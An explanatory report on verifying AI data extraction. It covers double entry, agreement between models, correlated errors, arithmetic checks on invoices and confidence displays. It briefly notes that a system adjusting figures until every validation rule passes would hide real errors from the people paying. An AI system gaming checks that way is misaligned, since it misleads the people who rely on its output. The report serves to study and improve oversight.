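In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter 30 data sheets by typing them twice, typing them once and checking visually, or typing them once without checking. The visual checkers had about 30 times as many errors as the students who typed everything twice, and did not do significantly better than those who didn't check. Professionals would probably do better than undergraduates, but a reviewer who looks back and forth between an AI system's output and the source is doing much the same thing as the visual checkers. Typing the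 data again forces a person to reread the original, while someone who already has an answer in front of them can easily see what they expect to see.

### Error rates with and without a second entry

Garza and colleagues collected 93 papers, published from 1978 to 2008, that reported error rates in clinical data. They removed outliers and pooled the results for four methods. In record abstraction, a person finds the required information in a patient's medical record. In optical scanning, software recognises marks or characters on a form. The other two methods are single and double entry from a structured form.

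| Method | Pooled error rate | Range, in errors per 10,000 fields |
|---|---:|---:|
| Record abstraction | 6.57% | 70 to 2,784 |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 2 to 358 |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 4 to 650 |
| Double entry | 0.14% | 4 to 33 |

These figures don't establish that a second entry cuts errors in half, because they come from different studies, with different forms, staff and rules about what counts as an error. Only eight of the papers made their own comparison. Garza and colleagues note that counting rules alone can change an error rate by a factor of two or more, which is as large as the gap between single and double entry. Teams that use double entry may also be more careful in other ways.

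The much higher error rate for record abstraction can't be attributed to the method either, since abstraction is a harder task. The person has to find the right passage in a long record and decide what it means before typing anything. Extracting figures from research papers is closer to abstraction than to typing from a form, so the low error rates of data entry are probably the wrong benchmark for an AI system that does it.

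Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012) made a fairer comparison in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* by processing the same questionnaires, from 200 Danish hip-replacement patients, with several methods. In 21,608 check-box fields, single entry produced eight errors, double entry one and automatic scanning one. The difference between single and double entry is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), but with only nine errors between them, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. In 99 handwritten numbers, single entry produced two errors, double entry one and scanning three, which is too few to show which method is more accurate.

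The scanner also stopped and prompted an operator for help whenever it could not interpret an answer, which happened for 20% of the handwritten numbers but for no more than about 2% of the check-box items on any questionnaire.

Paulsen and colleagues counted a value as correct if all the methods gave the same result, and checked the paper form only if they differed. This was a sensible way to save work, but their error rates leave out any mistake that every method made. The same problem affects some claims of perfect accuracy. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* gives a final entry error rate of 0% at all four of its sites after staff had corrected the differences. The 0% means that no known disagreements remained, but some fields may still have contained the same error in both entries.

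### When a second entry is not worth its cost

Some teams don't think double entry is worthwhile. Pronker, Geerts and colleagues (2011), in *Improving the quality of drug research or simply increasing its cost?*, examined three early-stage drug trials run by one contractor. They concluded that double entry and the sponsors' queries about the data were both inefficient uses of time and money for detecting discrepancies. According to *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*, the research unit behind that cancer trial has trained staff enter each form only once. The unit believes that doubling the time and cost adds little accuracy when software already checks the entries for invalid and statistically unusual values.

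These conclusions are compatible with the favourable results, because entering data a second time can only expose errors made the first time. In the West African project, staff found 22,479 discrepancies in about 1.06 million values at the Dioro site, or one for every 47 values. At Gambissara they found 212 in about 1.43 million, or one for every 6,800. Double entry was clearly useful at Dioro, but at Gambissara staff might have used their time better on other work.

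A team may not know in advance which kind of site it has. The managers of the Philippine vaccine trial considered dropping double entry after a year because the errors seemed very minor. They decided to keep double entry after finding that error rates had taken six or seven months to settle and were still high on some forms, including the one for serious adverse events. *A quantifiable alternative to double data entry* (2000) proposes a cheaper option, in which staff enter the data once and check a planned sample of records, sized to the quality they need.

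A second check may not teach people to make fewer errors. In *Double–blind control of the data manager*, Mauri, Karampoiki and colleagues (2008) followed one data manager through four rounds of work. After each round, a colleague went through the mistakes that checkers had found, but the error rate did not fall. The study involved only one person and did not test double entry, but it suggests that the benefit of a check comes from correcting the errors it finds.

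Having a second person enter the data roughly doubles the labour, whereas a second reading by AI usually costs little compared with paying a person. The main expense is then settling disagreements between the readings, so a designer has to make sure that most of them reveal real errors.

### Carrying the method over to AI

*Why AI should read every number twice* (Oberoi, 2026), an opinion piece by a software company's technology chief, describes how the company adapted double entry to AI systems that read field sheets, laboratory certificates and other paper records. The piece gives no test results, but the design clearly follows the clinical procedure. The system reads each value twice, converts both readings to a standard form and compares them. If they differ, a person sees both next to the original document, along with a suggested reading and the reason for it. The person approves or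 corrects the suggestion, and the system stores the decision.

As with human clerks, the second reading should start from the original document, not the first answer. Oberoi warns that a model shown an earlier reading tends to repeat it, so the system copies the mistake at extra expense. Asking a model "Is this value correct?" shows it the first answer, so this does not count as a second reading. A designer can use two different models or run one model in two separate sessions, although one model is more likely to make the same error twice.

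Conversion to a standard form matters because software that compares raw text will report a difference between "2.0" and "2.00". With thousands of such false alarms, the reviewer would soon be back to checking everything. The following examples show what a comparison should treat as equal and what it should not:

| Kind of value | First reading | Second reading | Result after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
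| Number | 2.0 | 2.00 | Same |
| Number | 1.5 | 15 | Different |
| Unit | 0.5 g | 500 mg | Same |
| Unit | 50 mg | 50 µg | Different |
| Date | 12 March 2026 | 2026-03-12 | Same |
| Identifier | BH3 | BH03 | Same, if the organisation uses both for one sample |

Ordinary code can do these conversions and gives the same result every time, but a careless rule can erase a real disagreement. If the code rounds to whole numbers, 2.0 and 2.4 become equal. If it removes leading zeros from identifiers, it may merge two different samples. If it treats an empty field as zero, the reviewer won't learn that one reader found no value. Dates such as 03/04/2026 are especially troublesome because the code has to know whether the document puts the day or the month first. Keeping the original text of both readings is safest, because somebody can then trace a bad conversion later.

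Free text is harder to standardise. *From API to Action* compared four models that extracted data from 67 clinical trials. The models agreed less than half the time on which part of the body a treatment targeted, yet experts rated their answers as 93.7% to 98.9% accurate on average. Most of the disagreements came from interchangeable wording or from trials that had no target to extract, so a reviewer who checked every disagreement would have found few errors.

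Even real disagreements have different causes. Under *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the plan for a study of AI in prostate cancer detection, researchers extract data twice and sort each discrepancy by cause: an ambiguous source, an error by the human annotator, or an error by the model. Rewriting the prompt can help only with the model's errors. If a medical record supports two interpretations, a better model will not remove the ambiguity.

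People run into the same problem when they extract data. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* used two trained people to assess each article and an expert to settle their disagreements. It found that many disagreements were about definitions. For example, it corrected about a third of the "data sharing" labels it audited, because people had disagreed about what should count as sharing data. If one field produces far more disagreements than the rest, the team should probably check the instructions for that field before blaming the readers.

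Some teams hand the disagreements to another model instead of a person. The review *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) used two models to assess each study without access to each other's answers, and a third to decide only the disputed fields. It explicitly did not claim that two models were equivalent to two independent human extractors. This saves labour, but when the third model picks the wrong answer, it also removes the disagreement that would have alerted a person.

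### How accurate are values on which models agree?

Researchers tried a version of this in April 2024, using GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus to extract 23 kinds of information from publications about prostate cancer trials. In 17 publications not used to develop the prompts, the models agreed on 342 of 391 items, or 87%, and the agreed answers were 94% accurate. Where they disagreed, GPT-4-turbo was right only 41% of the time and Claude 50%, so disagreement was a strong sign of error. People judged whether the answers matched, so the test didn't show that software could do this.

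The researchers then showed each model the other's answer and asked it to reconsider. The models came to agree on 25 of the 49 disputed items, but only 76% of those new agreements were right. Agreement reached after models see each other's answers is weaker evidence than agreement between separate readings, and a system that records both as "agreed" hides this difference from its users.

Running one model twice can also help expose errors. Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, put the same questions about 11 papers to GPT-4o from two separate accounts in May 2024. They rated each answer on a five-point scale from completely correct to false, and the two sessions received the same rating for 94.1% of items. This agreement was 98.2% when the paper contained the requested information but 77.2% when it did not. The model was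 also more likely to give false information when the paper had no answer, so the ratings differed more often where false answers were more likely.

Those models are now several generations old. Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with four newer models: Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. They reported it in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*. Each model extracted 22 variables from 91 articles about AI for brain imaging. The researchers excluded eight items that all four models had marked "not reported", which left 1,994 to analyse.

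Researchers compared the most common answer with a reference that human experts had prepared, first by exact match and then by meaning. In the second comparison, three reviewers accepted differences such as an abbreviation in place of the full term.

| Agreement among the four models | Items | Correct by exact match | Correct by meaning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All four agree | 910 | 85.8% | 95.3% |
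| Three agree | 330 | 52.7% | 72.7% |
| Two agree, the others each differ | 321 | 29.6% | 72.0% |
| Two against two | 88 | no majority | no majority |
| All four differ | 345 | no majority | no majority |

Judged by meaning, each model alone was right 80.5% to 83.4% of the time, so anyone relying on a single model would have accepted a wrong answer for about one item in five or six. When all the models agreed, only about one item in 21 was wrong. But they all agreed on just 45.6% of items, which leaves more than half for a person to check.

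Many of the remaining disagreements were probably only about wording. When all four answers differed, at least one had the same meaning as the reference in 96.2% of cases, but at least one matched it exactly in only 22.3%. Converting the answers to a standard form more effectively might have turned many of these disagreements into agreements. The reviewer's job is also easier than the number of disagreements suggests, because the right answer is usually among those shown.

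How often unanimous answers were right depended heavily on the kind of variable. Sanlier and colleagues had sorted the variables into three levels of complexity before the analysis. By exact match, unanimous answers were right 96.6% of the time for simple variables, 73.2% for medium ones and 38.1% for complex ones, though the last figure comes from only 21 items, of which eight were right. Exact matching also overstated the models' errors, since two thirds of all the apparent errors in unanimous answers disappeared when the reviewers compared meanings. The improvement was smallest for complex variables, so wording probably explains only part of their lower accuracy.

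The models agreed unanimously on about 82% of the simple items, half of the medium ones and only 3% of the complex ones. A system that accepted only unanimous answers would therefore have sent almost all of the complex items to a person. Restricting automatic acceptance to simple variables would have left 524 automatically accepted items, or 26.3% of the total, with an exact-match error rate of 3.4%.

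Sanlier and colleagues estimate that a team could save 59% of its reviewing effort by accepting unanimous answers, quickly checking those on which three models agree, and fully reviewing the rest. They simulated the saving without timing any reviewers, assuming that accepting an answer takes no effort and that a quick check takes a fifth as much as a full review. The 330 quick checks then take as much effort as 66 full reviews, and adding the 754 items that need a full review gives 820, compared with 1,994 for reviewing everything. If a quick check took half as much effort as a full review, the saving would still be about 54%. Most of the saving comes from not checking the unanimous answers, 43 of which were wrong even when judged by meaning.

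Users can also compare an AI's reading with a human one. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026) compares several machine transcriptions of a historical directory of physicians with a version that people had double-entered. For the 1921 volume, which has roughly 150,000 entries, an AI-assisted parser recovered 97.45% of the entries in the human version. The remaining 3,800 or so, which it missed or read differently, are far fewer to check than the whole directory. Either version may be wrong, so someone has to check each difference against the scanned page.

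## What happens when both readings make the same mistake?

All four of Sanlier and colleagues' models agreed on 43 wrong answers, and comparing their readings could not have exposed any of these errors. More accurate readers make fewer shared errors, but the number also depends heavily on whether they misread the same values and give the same wrong answer.

### How correlation multiplies joint errors

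A *joint error* is a value that both readers get wrong. Its probability is

p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two readers' error rates and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. ρ is 0 if a mistake by one reader makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and 1 if they are wrong about exactly the same values. The product p₁·p₂ is the probability of a joint error when the errors are independent, and the rest of the formula is what correlation adds.

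Suppose two readers each get 1% of 10,000 values wrong. If their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the probability that both get a given value wrong is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or about one value in 10,000. If ρ is 0.3, the probability is 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00307, or about 31 values.

| Correlation ρ | Values both readers get wrong | Values only one reader gets wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 198 |
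| 0.1 | 11 | 178 |
| 0.3 | 31 | 139 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

Comparing the entries of Kawado and colleagues' two human operators missed 11.7% of the first operator's errors, so ρ for that pair was probably a little over 0.1.

Correlated errors also make the process look better than it is, because the readers disagree less often. Suppose a team switches to a different second model and the number of disagreements falls from 198 to 139. The new model may be more accurate, or it may share more of the first model's mistakes. The team can't tell which from the number of disagreements.

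A joint error stays hidden only if the two wrong values also match. The chance of a match depends on the kind of answer. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two readers who are both wrong always match. Two random guesses at a long number almost never match, but readers don't usually guess at random. A smudge that makes a 3 look like an 8 will lead both readers to write 8.

### Programmers who made the same mistakes

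Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago with *N-version programming*, in which several people separately write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. Some systems compared only two versions. The Airbus A310's flap controls disconnected if their two programs disagreed for long enough, and a Swedish railway system turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. Engineers also proposed testing safety software by accepting any output on which two versions agreed. These methods all assumed that programs written independently would fail independently.

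In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then they ran every program on another million.

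Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together.

Copying probably doesn't explain the shared faults, because all those that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong result when a computer works with limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The students largely agreed on which parts of the task were hardest, so some of the shared faults probably came from the problem itself. Testing may also have removed the less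 common mistakes and left the common ones.

Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had studied only one small program, and that multiple versions might still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicted. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and got a similar result. They tested 48 programs written in three languages by various combinations of agent and model. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared across different agents and in all three languages.

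Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one especially bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. In the worst groups of three, voting removed the unusual errors but not the shared one, so they still failed on 419 tests, about as many as the shared mistake affected.

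### Do AI models choose the same wrong answer?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions. Two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. At that rate, about 18 of the 31 joint errors in the earlier example would stay hidden. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Two models that were both wrong matched 42% of the time there, compared with 13% for random choices.

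When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate overall, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm implies that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would do so on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. Sharing a developer added only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer or architecture mattered at least as much as accuracy.

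Some of these matches may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. As models improve, questions with wrong keys make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, more than 11 of the 15 models got right individually but fewer than the 90.5% scored by the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

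At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't show which model is right. Disagreement is more useful for deciding which answers to send to a person. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so at most 5% of their unanimous answers were wrong. But a lawyer would have to answer at least 205 of the 305 questions.

Adding more models would not have solved some of the hardest questions. Several were about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and one depended on a court ruling issued after the models' training. Another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Readers given the same incomplete or faulty material will make joint errors, however different the readers are.

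Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much information a larger panel provides. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.39. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent voters as k/(1 + (k−1)ρ), where k is the number of voters. For this panel, that is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2.

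All nine models were wrong on 51 of Kohli's items. On 22 of these they didn't all choose the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would have exposed the problem. On the other 29 they all gave the same wrong answer. The panel was unanimous on 319 items in total and right on 90.9% of those. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so "wrong" here means that a model differed from the majority of 100 human annotators.

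### Choosing a different second reader

A different model is usually a better second reader than another run of the same one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) simulated majority votes among programs that 12 models had written for 224 problems. Votes among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the reliability gain they would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. That share fell below 30% when one model had written all the programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

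It is less clear that the second model should come from another family (a line of related models, such as Llama or Qwen). Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true. They compared the models mainly through *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They measured joint error as the share of false claims that both readers accepted.

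With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 across families. Joint error barely changed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type, the correlation was again lower across families, but joint error was slightly higher, at 8.9% across families and 8.4% within them. This increase came from the two families that had only one model each, because those models were less accurate than average, and it disappeared when the researchers left them out.

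The lower correlation made so little difference partly because these readers were wrong roughly a fifth of the time, so they would have made many joint errors even if their errors had been independent. Correlation matters more when readers are accurate. With error rates of 1%, by the formula for joint error, the same drop from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint errors among 10,000 values from about 37 to 27. Gorbett and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence against mixing families for tasks that readers do accurately, such as reading typed invoices. But it is a good reason not to choose a pair by family alone, because joint error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs.

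### Finding joint errors through contradictions

A team would normally need labelled data to measure the joint error rate of its own pair of readers. Gorbett and colleagues propose a *consistency floor*, a lower limit on that rate that a team can calculate without knowing any right answers. Each reader separately judges two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A reader that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If both readers accept both claims, they have made a joint error on the false one, whichever it is.

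Suppose two readers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The joint error rate is 10% and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other four, the readers accept "larger" and reject "smaller". Their answers are wrong but consistent, so the team can't distinguish them from correct ones without the right answers.

The floor can be far below the true rate. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the floor revealed 30% to 78% of joint errors in the models' own answers, depending on the dataset, and 5% to 77% for the probes. A designer would probably prefer readers that rarely contradict themselves, but the floor is least informative for those readers. A floor of zero is therefore not evidence that joint errors are rare.

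Consistency checks can miss an error that both readings share, which is a serious limitation for document processing. Suppose two models both misread an invoice total of 350 as 850. Both will answer yes when asked whether the total is above 500, and no when asked whether it is 500 or less. These answers are consistent, so the check doesn't detect the error.

### Checks that do not need a second opinion

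Other figures on the invoice might expose the wrong total. Peppol's *IBR-CO-15*, a rule for electronic invoices, requires the total with tax to equal the total without tax plus the tax, and treats any violation as fatal. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar checks on company accounts. Subtotals must match the rows above them, and total assets must equal total liabilities plus equity. A system for investment statements in *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) multiplies the quantity of each holding by its price and flags values that don't match. A person then compares the sum of the holdings in each account with the printed total.

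Ordinary code should do the arithmetic. A language model asked to check a sum may misread the smudged figure the same way again, or make a new mistake in the calculation. Code does neither, because it works only with the extracted numbers and its arithmetic is reliable.

A range check needs only one value. A blood potassium level of 41 mmol/L isn't compatible with life, so a range check would catch 4.1 misread as 41. It would not catch 4.1 misread as 4.7, because both are ordinary results. A narrower range would catch more misreadings but also flag more of the truly abnormal results. Code can also check the order of dates. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives the example of an invoice date, which should come before the due date.

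Some identifiers have a built-in check. An international bank account number (IBAN) includes two check digits, which the bank sets so that rearranging the number and dividing it by 97 leaves a remainder of 1. Misreading any single digit changes the remainder. But the check can't show that the account belongs to the right supplier, so the system should also compare the number with the supplier's record.

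Comparing documents helps check many other values. The sample number on a laboratory certificate should match the one on the request form, and the order number on an invoice should belong to an order that the buyer placed. *Frontiers in FinTech* (2026) describes a system that compares the same financial figure in a PDF report and a spreadsheet. The system raises an alert if the difference, divided by the spreadsheet's figure, exceeds a chosen threshold. If revenue is 10.4 million in the report and 10.0 million in the spreadsheet, the difference is 4%.

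Auditors have long made this kind of comparison. Checking the report against the spreadsheet can reveal more than rereading the report, because a smudge or confusing layout in the report won't affect the spreadsheet. But the comparison won't catch a mistake that someone copied from the report into the spreadsheet.

### An invoice that both readers get wrong

Suppose an invoice lists three items that cost 640, 360 and 240 euros. The subtotal is 1,240 euros, tax at 20% is 248 and the total is 1,488. A crease runs through the subtotal, and both readers mistake the 4 for a 9:

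| Figure | On the page | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Items | 640, 360, 240 | 640, 360, 240 | 640, 360, 240 |
| Subtotal | 1,240 | 1,290 | 1,290 |
| Tax at 20% | 248 | 248 | 248 |
| Total | 1,488 | 1,488 | 1,488 |

The readings agree on every figure, so a system that only compared them would accept the invoice. Code can run three checks on the same readings:

- The items should add up to the subtotal, but they come to 1,240, not 1,290.
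- The tax should be 20% of the subtotal, but 20% of 1,290 is 258, not 248.
- The subtotal plus tax should equal the total, but 1,290 + 248 is 1,538, not 1,488.

A single failed check would show only that the figures are inconsistent. Here all three checks involve the subtotal, and all three would pass if it were 1,240, so the code can suggest that value to a reviewer. The reviewer should still look at the page, because the supplier may have printed the wrong subtotal.

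Correct readings sometimes break the rules. In *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025) applied arithmetic rules to two sets of hand-labelled receipts. Even with the human labels, 3.5% of receipts in one set and 4.5% in the other broke at least one rule, most often because the code had confused decimal points and commas. Some receipts were cropped or faded, or had discounts that the rules didn't cover, and a few contained wrong sums. A system that adjusted figures until every rule passed would hide those wrong sums from the person paying the bill.

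Designers also have to decide how exact the match should be. Hemmer and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.5% for rounding. With that tolerance, a subtotal misread as 1,245 would pass all three checks in the example. Peppol's rule works to the nearest cent and would catch the error.

### Errors that pass every rule

Hemmer and colleagues also trained a small language model to extract the contents of receipts, and counted a receipt as correct only if every field was right. On the easier set, the model got 74 of every 100 receipts right. The rules flagged 12 of the 26 wrong ones and missed the other 14, and they also flagged three correct receipts. As a result, 83.5% of the receipts that passed every rule were correct. On the harder set, about three quarters of the receipts that passed still contained an error. The model dates from 2024 and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the results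 show that an extracted receipt can satisfy all the arithmetic and still be wrong.

A document may also pass because the code had little to check. Testing a sum requires every figure in it. When a figure was missing, Hemmer and colleagues' code calculated it from the others where it could, and a total calculated from the items will always match them. A document could therefore pass more easily when the model extracted less from it. A system should record which rules it could test using figures from the page, so that an invoice with no readable total doesn't look as safe as one whose total adds up.

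Names, dates and many reference numbers aren't part of any sum, so arithmetic can't check them. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of checks on invoices and advertising orders for the Singapore bank OCBC. Rule-based checks added little, because the wrong values had valid formats and the documents contained no identifiers with check digits. In one case, a model confused the sender with the recipient, and in another, it gave the time of printing as the date of issue. Both times, it had put real text from the page in the wrong field, with a stated confidence of about 95%.

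Checking where a value appeared on the page was more useful. Jin and colleagues' system looked up earlier documents with a similar layout and tested whether the value was where that field usually appears. It combined this position check with the rules and with measures of how legible the text was. The combined score had an AUROC above 0.90 on all three sets of documents, compared with at most 0.74 for the models' stated confidence. The system needed labelled documents for training, and the position check adds little when a supplier uses a completely new layout.

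Some errors preserve every relationship that the rules test. If both readers mistake Singapore dollars for US dollars, all the sums still work. They also work if both read milligrams as micrograms throughout a table, although a range check might expose that error. Two mistakes can also cancel out, as when both readers read one item as ten euros too high and another as ten euros too low.

Even a perfect reading of an invoice can record something false. If a supplier bills for ten boxes but delivers nine, the invoice can still add up to the last cent. To catch the error, the buyer would have to compare the invoice with a delivery record made by someone who counted the boxes.

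## Do confidence displays help people catch errors?

Second readings, arithmetic rules and comparisons with other records all leave some errors for a person to find. Designers often show the system's confidence next to each output to help that person. Users seem to want this. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways they checked its answers.

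Experiments show that confidence displays can change how much people rely on a system. It is much less certain that they help people reject incorrect outputs in particular.

### Five forms of display

Suppose a system reads an invoice total as 1,488 euros and the designer wants to show that the reading is doubtful:

| Form | What the user might see |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "1,488 euros (60% confident)" |
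| High, medium or low label | "1,488 euros (low confidence)" |
| Hedged wording | "I'm not sure, but the total seems to be 1,488 euros" |
| Highlighted words | "1,488" on a red background, with the other words unmarked |
| Marks on reasoning steps | Separate scores for "the items add up to 1,240" and "the tax rate is 20%" |

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some took it as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between these meanings within one interview. One participant thought high confidence meant that the AI had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." A high score gives that user a reason to skip checking, even if it is only the model's estimate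 of its own accuracy.

Confidence expressed in words is no easier to interpret. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began with "I am certain it's". But the rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's", which many writers would use interchangeably. All the percentages are multiples of four, so each probably comes from about 25 judgements. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but a difference of 40 points is harder to dismiss. If a designer lets the model choose its own hedges, the choice of adverb may affect users more than the model's actual confidence does.

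### What a display has to do

A confidence display can help people catch errors only if its scores distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. It also has to change what users do, mainly when the output is wrong.

Suppose a display makes users ten percentage points less likely to accept any output, right or wrong. In an experiment where half of the outputs are wrong, the extra correct rejections and the extra mistaken ones cancel out. If only 1% are wrong, the share of correct decisions falls by 9.8 points. Several of the experiments below used wrong answers half of the time, which makes general suspicion look more useful than it would be with an accurate system. (If users check the outputs they doubt instead of rejecting them, they lose time and not accuracy.)

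*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* shows how much depends on the quality of the signal. In its user study, 210 people read recorded conversations in which a person tells an AI system which puzzle pieces to place. They had to decide whether to accept each placement. Most could not see the puzzle board, so they had to judge from the AI's messages, which differed between groups of about 42 people:

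| What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, with hedges where the model's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
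| Original message and the board itself | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

For the most successful hedges, the researchers used the right answers to decide which placements to hedge. No real system could do that, but the result shows that people can make good use of an accurate warning. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty are closer to what a company could deploy, but on these placements that uncertainty was no better than chance at distinguishing right placements from wrong ones (AUROC 0.5). Adding these hedges to the description reduced acceptance of wrong placements by 7 points and of right ones by nearly 19, so participants would have done better with the description alone.

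The plain description contained no confidence signal, but it cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points by giving participants something to compare with the instruction. Participants were judging recordings, so people might act differently in a live task.

### Scores that changed acceptance but not accuracy

The jigsaw hedges failed because the signal was poor. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that even a good signal may not be enough. They asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a prediction, saw information from an AI model, and then chose whether to use their own prediction or the model's. They earned five cents for a correct final prediction and lost two for a wrong one. Some saw the model's confidence as a frequency, such as being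 correct "8 times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had confirmed that these figures matched the model's accuracy well.

As intended, the scores made participants more selective about when they used the model's predictions. Without the scores, participants used the predictions about equally often whatever the model's confidence. With them, participants used the predictions more often when confidence was above 80%, with little change between 50% and 80%. However, the scores did not make participants' final predictions more accurate.

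Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model and the participants struggled with the same cases. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level. When its confidence was low, participants could rely only on their own judgement, which was no better. They already mostly agreed with the model when its confidence was high, so showing them the confidence score could improve few decisions. The researchers also told some participants the marital status of the person in each case, which the model didn't know, but this made no significant difference. Each combination of conditions had only nine participants, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

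Better calibration might not have solved the problem. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people tended to perform better when the scores were skewed towards over- or underconfidence. It also cites Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez's theoretical explanation of why ordinary calibration can fail. A score may be accurate given all the information available to the model and still mislead a user who has more information.

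Suppose a model gives 100 values a confidence of 70%, and half of them come from creased pages. If 45 of the 50 values from clean pages are right, but only 25 of the 50 from creased pages are, then 70% matches the overall accuracy but is too low for clean pages and too high for creased ones. A reviewer who notices a crease can't tell how far to lower the score, because they don't know whether the model has already allowed for it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez propose taking the person's own confidence into account when calibrating the model's.

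### What people infer from the wording of an answer

Most chatbots show no confidence score, so users judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these judgements with the models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now several generations old.

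The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations had lost most of the information about errors that was in the models' internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

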